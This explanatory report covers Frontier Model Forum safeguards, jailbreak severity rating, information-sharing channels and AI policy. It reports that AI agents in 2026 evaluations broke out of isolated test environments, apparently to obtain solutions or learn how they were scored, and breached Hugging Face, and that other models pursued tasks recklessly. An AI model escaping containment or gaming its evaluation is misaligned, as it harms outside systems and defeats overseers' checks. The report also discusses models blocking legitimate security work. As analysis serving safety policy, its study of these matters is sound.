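The Frontier Model Forum uses the same five types of safeguard for cyber as for biology, but their relative importance changes. Developers can at least try to filter out detailed information about biological weapons, but dangerous cyber knowledge is harder to separate from useful knowledge because defenders look for the same flaws as attackers. The Forum describes methods for removing cyber capabilities as largely experimental, and developers do not widely use them.

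Refusals and filters have a similar problem, because a security consultant and a criminal might ask for help with the same task in the same words. To tell them apart, a filter may need information about the user and the target. Developers can also train a model to give a partial answer, such as one that explains a flaw and how to fix it but doesn't provide a working attack.

Most people who ask models for security help are defenders, so strict filters can obstruct legitimate work, as *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) points out. The paper, written for Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, counts the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. On 1,849 cyber misuse prompts, the leading open-weight model gave a prohibited response 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time,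 and the best two less than 1%. Safeguards can evidently block most direct requests, but attackers can turn to an open-weight model instead.

Developers may decide to block a lot of legitimate work, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. In July 2026, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign uses. Ransomware is prohibited, and penetration testing, in which professionals attack a client's systems with permission, is classed as high-risk dual-use. Anthropic said it expected to block high-risk dual-use requests until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors". It also blocks many low-risk requests as a safety margin.

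Vetted access is one way to address this problem. A developer checks who the users are, then gives trusted defenders capabilities that it withholds from the public. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber work this way. A developer can also release a new model to security professionals first, which gives them time to find and fix flaws before attackers can use the same capabilities.

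The vetting can fail. The Frontier Model Forum notes that applicants can fabricate credentials, trusted people can change employers, and legitimate organisations can have malicious insiders. Manual checks are also difficult to scale. Meserole identified small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government as especially vulnerable, but small organisations may lack the staff to meet the requirements, so some of the defenders who most need these models may find it hardest to get access.

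### Rating the severity of jailbreaks

Because developers leave dual-use capabilities in their models, they also need to know how serious it is when someone gets around the safeguards. Some jailbreaks produce answers of little practical use, while others could give an attacker dangerous capabilities. In *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, the Frontier Model Forum announced a common way to rate jailbreaks, so that developers can deal with the most dangerous first. On 10 November, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) compared it to CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws.

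Version 1.0 combines scores for capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. These categories closely resemble the four in a draft that Anthropic published in July 2026, which explains how such scoring can work:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or tasks it works on.
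- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique receives the full score.

In Anthropic's draft, assessors add the scores and convert the total to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that provides no capability gain is level 0, however easy it is to find or use. Assessors can raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they cannot lower it.

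Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious at the time if it let a model find Log4Shell before other tools could. The same jailbreak would now rate 0, because every scanner can detect the flaw.

That drop makes sense for a flaw defenders already know about. But measuring against current tools can also produce the "risk creep" that affects uplift thresholds. If one developer releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of a better-protected rival may score lower, even though the capability is just as dangerous.

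The Forum plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. Its announcement included no results, so it is too early to know whether the framework makes findings comparable. Representatives of five member firms praised the framework in the announcement. The announcement included no statement from Meta, though that alone does not show that Meta disagrees. The Forum is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026.

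### Breaches during developers' own tests

Jailbreak ratings cover people's attempts to misuse a model. But in several incidents in 2026, models entered outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CSIS, citing OpenAI, says the agents were trying to get the test solutions so they could cheat. METR, an independent evaluator, gives a somewhat different motive in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). It found that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation calculated their scores.

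Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

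The incidents added to pressure for coordination. OpenAI and more than 130 other organisations called for a joint response to AI-enabled security threats (Telecompaper, *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*). Within weeks of the breaches, the White House finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking capabilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

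The Forum's autonomous threshold covers the kind of ability these models showed, but the Forum's safeguards mainly address hostile users. Vetting users would not have helped, because the developers themselves were running the tests. Refusals and filters may not be in place during capability tests.

Safety here depends heavily on containment. The February report describes isolated environments as a safety feature of some tests but does not discuss what to do if the isolation fails. The Forum's June 2026 brief on AI agents is more relevant. Meserole explained in his testimony that a model's failures are hard to predict, so developers can limit the damage with fixed controls on its environment and tools. Developers still have to check that those controls work. In Anthropic's tests, for example, models that were supposed to be in a simulation had an internet connection.

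## Sharing sensitive information and working with governments

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum published guidance on reporting the results of biology tests on AI models, and its members signed an agreement to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Both steps were meant to settle who should see sensitive findings about the models.

### Reporting tiers for biology tests

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the information from a test into three tiers. Under its precautionary approach, developers share information more widely only when they are highly confident that this will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

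Suppose a developer asks 40 novices to find the fault in a harmless laboratory procedure. Half use the developer's model, and the other half use only the internet. The table shows where three hypothetical results would go.

| Tier | Who receives the information | Typical contents | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question, general methods, main findings, limitations | 12 of 20 people with the model found the fault, compared with 8 of 20 without it |
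| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation | The model helped most at a stage that the developer considers a bottleneck for attackers |
| 3. Private | Those who must act, such as the developer or a national security agency | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets | A certain kind of prompt gets this model past its safeguards |

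The developer could move the third result to a wider tier after fixing the weakness, or after a set period such as 12 months. Before then, it could tell trusted networks that a model has a weakness, without naming the model or the method.

The tiers are only defaults, and for eight of the 18 categories of information, the right tier may depend on what the test finds. For example, developers should normally name the models they tested, but not if doing so would direct attackers to an especially vulnerable one.

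Experts disagreed about some cases, such as whether developers should publish how they had enhanced a model for a test (for example, with extra tools or training). Many wanted this published because other researchers need it to reproduce the result, but others worried that it would help people misuse the model. Without a consensus, the Frontier Model Forum put this information in the second tier, though it suggested that developers could publish general facts such as the number of hours they spent.

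Some experts also wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check a claim that supports releasing the model. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Each choice is reasonable by itself, but together they give the public more detail about reassuring results than about alarming ones.

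### The information-sharing agreement

The tiers describe what developers should disclose but do not provide a secure way to do it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, from 28 March 2025, introduced a channel for the member firms. It covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in a model or its safeguards. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data used to train a model.
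- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Firms might share information about the attackers or their methods.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with CBRN weapons or cyber attacks, or acting autonomously in dangerous ways.

Before the agreement, the Forum had tried a simpler form of sharing. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the Forum notified researchers at the other firms.

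In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity.

The firms are competitors, which limits what they can exchange. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and firms could use a channel for sharing safety information to coordinate prices or release dates. They also want to protect trade secrets. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

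The agreement also limits recipients to using the information for nine purposes, all related to safety or security, such as detecting threats, testing models and improving safeguards. For example, a firm could use a jailbreak shared by a rival to test its own filters or to create training data that closes a known safety gap.

Outsiders cannot tell how well the channel works. The Forum says sharing has led to "concrete" improvements, but in its updates it does not identify them or disclose how many items each firm contributed, how quickly, or what it held back. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the non-profit Future of Life Institute's assessment of AI companies, found that the details of how the agreement is implemented and used were unclear.

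Some of this secrecy is necessary, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish the number of reports and the typical time to a fix without describing any vulnerability.

At first, the channel included only the six members. The Forum plans to test voluntary sharing with other frontier AI companies and to explore appropriate sharing with governments. Wider participation would help more developers fix shared weaknesses, but it would also give more people access to sensitive material.

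### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief from May 2026, separates three activities that people often confuse:

- **Information sharing** is the continuing exchange of knowledge to prevent future harm. Information can flow in every direction among firms, researchers and governments.
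- **Incident reporting** is a formal notice to an authority after a specific event. A law or other obligation usually requires it, and the information mostly flows one way.
- **Incident response** is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it. The affected developer usually leads it, sometimes with help from outside specialists or government agencies.

In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, for example, stopping the agents and securing the affected systems would be incident response. Notifying a designated authority would be incident reporting, and explaining to other developers how the agents had escaped would be information sharing.

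The Forum argues that reporting rules should define an incident precisely. If the definition is too broad, serious cases may get lost among minor ones. If it is vague, firms will interpret it differently and their reports will be hard to compare. The Forum also warns against deadlines that assume a firm already knows the cause of an incident. Rules could instead require the basic facts quickly and a full analysis later.

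Near misses, such as an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment, are a harder case. The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary channels are generally better for these events, and warns that firms will share less if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. With voluntary channels, however, a regulator may never learn about a pattern of near misses that the firms have discussed among themselves.

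Other industries offer several models for combining the two kinds of channel. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine case studies from safety-critical industries and treats near-miss reporting, mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as parts of the same design problem.

The Forum does not intend to run a mandatory system. In slides for a May 2026 workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also titled *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it said that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

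### Biology: research advice and DNA screening

The Forum also advises governments through public consultations. In October 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, asked for comments on AI models trained on chemical or biological data. The Forum's response, *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024), focused on how these specialised models interact with general-purpose ones. The Forum said researchers had done very little threat modelling of these interactions.

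The Forum recommended that researchers first work out how combining a general-purpose model with a specialised one could cause harm, then design tests for those scenarios. It said the tests should measure whether the general-purpose model can operate the specialised one or help a person do so. It also called for research on whether general-purpose models could help someone conceal the development of a biological threat or gain access to a restricted biological tool.

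These requests were for research rather than rules, and the Forum later did some of the work itself. It suggested in the comments that AI safety institutes help set norms for reporting test results, and published its own reporting tiers three months later. Its July 2026 brief on agents and biological tools again addressed how models interact.

US policy on DNA synthesis has changed more. The Forum's guidance on safeguards relies partly on DNA synthesis companies screening their orders, a defence that can work regardless of which AI model an attacker uses, or whether they use one at all.

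The US government has tied screening to research funding since 2024. Recipients of federal life sciences funding had to buy from suppliers that followed the government's screening framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency. The system relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

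On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced the framework with a stricter policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main requirements:

- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, using a system that NIST has verified.
- They must verify customers' identities, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.
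- Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse jobs that a verified system has not authorised. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.
- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years.

The policy had not taken full effect by December 2026. The government is introducing it in stages, with full implementation due in October 2027.

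It still applies only to buyers who receive federal life sciences funding. A supplier that serves both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers all suppliers.

Biosecurity experts found other gaps in the policy, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of reporting by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but worried about its exemption for short sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can modify DNA without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would have enough money to do so much work quickly.

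The leaders of some Forum members have publicly supported a broader law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and by leaders of DNA synthesis companies. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, but its members can still press for legislation.

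Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that a US law could also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep their access to the American market. She also warns of regulatory capture, where an industry gains too much influence over the rules that govern it.

### Cyber: government channels and requests to Congress

On cyber risks, developers mainly deal with the US government individually. Many have voluntary channels to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI tests advanced models and works with developers on standards. In his June 2026 testimony, Meserole cited a May 2026 Guardian report on a deal for the government to review some firms' models for national security risks before public release.

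A model's developer may know about a new danger before the organisations at risk do. Many of these organisations already exchange warnings through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), which cover particular industries such as energy and finance. Sector Coordinating Councils help each industry work with the government on security. Meserole said the Forum's channel complements these bodies. He preferred using existing channels to creating new ones because building on trusted relationships would be faster.

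He also asked policymakers to clarify what firms can share. AI developers need to know how antitrust and export control law apply to security information, and whether the public could obtain sensitive material that a firm gives voluntarily to a government agency. Without clear answers, a firm's lawyers may tell it not to share information even when sharing would be legal and useful.

Meserole especially wanted guidance on adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a more powerful one without permission. The new model can acquire the original's capabilities without its safeguards. If its developer releases it openly, attackers can use it without facing the original firm's filters or account checks. To detect distillation, firms may need to compare suspicious activity across their services, which raises antitrust questions.

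His other priorities included giving defenders early access to advanced capabilities, developing harder and more realistic tests, and adapting established security standards for AI agents. He advised that channels carry a few useful warnings instead of many reports.

### What California and the EU now require

Some practices that firms once adopted voluntarily are now legal duties. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

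Part of the law's definition of a catastrophic risk is that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But developers still choose the capability thresholds in their frameworks. California can penalise a firm for breaking its published rules, though the firm largely decides how strict they are.

By contrast, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect their models and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to meet these duties. Firms that sign its safety and security chapter agree to maintain a framework that covers CBRN threats, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

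Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. Meta refused to sign in 2025, for example, but the Act still applies to any of its models that meet the legal criteria.

Neither California nor the EU requires developers to follow the Forum's guidance. California's SB 53 requires them to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", so the Forum's documents may play a role in compliance. Both regimes resemble the Forum's description of a good framework, which includes thresholds, assessments and safeguards. This is weak evidence that the Forum influenced them, because it based its description on policies that companies had already published, which lawmakers could also read.

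### US interventions in model releases

The US government has also intervened in individual releases. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, contrasts two cases. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos to selected companies and government agencies. Two months later, it released Claude Fable to the public, and officials feared that users could get around its safeguards.

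The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to block foreign nationals from using Fable, and the company withdrew it worldwide. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) dates the intervention to 12 June and the return of Anthropic's models to 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

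These interventions went further than the government's formal policy. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let officials examine top models up to 30 days before release, and it stated that it did not create any licensing requirement.

SecureBio objects that officials conveyed their concerns about Fable informally, without an established process for judging the evidence. A shared scale for rating jailbreaks, like the one the Forum later announced, might have helped officials and Anthropic agree on how serious the weakness was. But it would not have settled who had the authority to stop the release, or what Anthropic had to prove before resuming it.

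### Criticisms of self-governance

Critics of self-regulation in AI raise three problems that also apply to the Forum.

**There is no enforcement.** Bill Gates said in September 2026 that self-regulation is not enough for AI, as Stan reported. SecureBio complains more specifically that even when developers let outside organisations test their models, nothing requires the developers to act on the findings. The Forum defends voluntary sharing on the grounds that firms will be less open if they fear penalties for what they disclose. This is a good reason to protect people who report problems, but it does not explain why safeguards should also be voluntary.

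**Other developers can ignore the rules.** SecureBio argues that access to AI models is inconsistent because each company decides separately who can use its models, and some release them openly. The Forum's plan to share information with other developers partly addresses this, and outside defences such as DNA screening also help, but a firm can decline to join the Forum's channel.

The firms write their own rules. SecureBio says developers often decide what outside testers may examine. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised self-policing by AI labs. The Forum responds that people who must follow a reporting rule should help define it because they understand how it would work in practice. That argument supports consulting the firms, but not giving them the final decision.

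In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) proposes independent standards and audits that build on companies' existing safety systems. He prefers this to a regulator controlled by the White House. Independent auditors could check whether firms keep their promises, provided the firms cannot choose lenient auditors or restrict what the auditors see.

The UK government also favours cooperation for now. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the AI Security Institute is not seeking to mandate requirements, but wants to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards.

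### The planned Standards Authority

The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI could address some of these criticisms by certifying outside auditors. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on testing and audits in September 2026, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*.

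The three firms originally wanted federal oversight. Stan reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The firms then planned to proceed without government oversight and considered several well-known people for chief executive. They had not explained what enforcement powers the body would have.

Those powers matter because the firms have taken FINRA as their model. FINRA can fine or expel its members, most US brokerage firms that deal with the public must join, and a federal agency supervises it. An AI body without these features would resemble FINRA mainly in being run by the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* had argued in July that a FINRA-style regulator's success would depend on such design choices.

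The government has since endorsed a form of self-regulation. On 29 September, President Trump published an accord signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. The firms committed to independent audits and strong internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as continuing the US self-regulatory approach. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) says the accord was in many ways a positive step but left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

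The accord did not create the Standards Authority, and the September reports on the proposed body do not describe a formal link with the Forum. All three firms behind the proposal are Forum members, but Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, another member, reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The new body could use the Forum's guidance as a starting point for its standards, but it would have to turn descriptions of common practice into requirements that an auditor could check.
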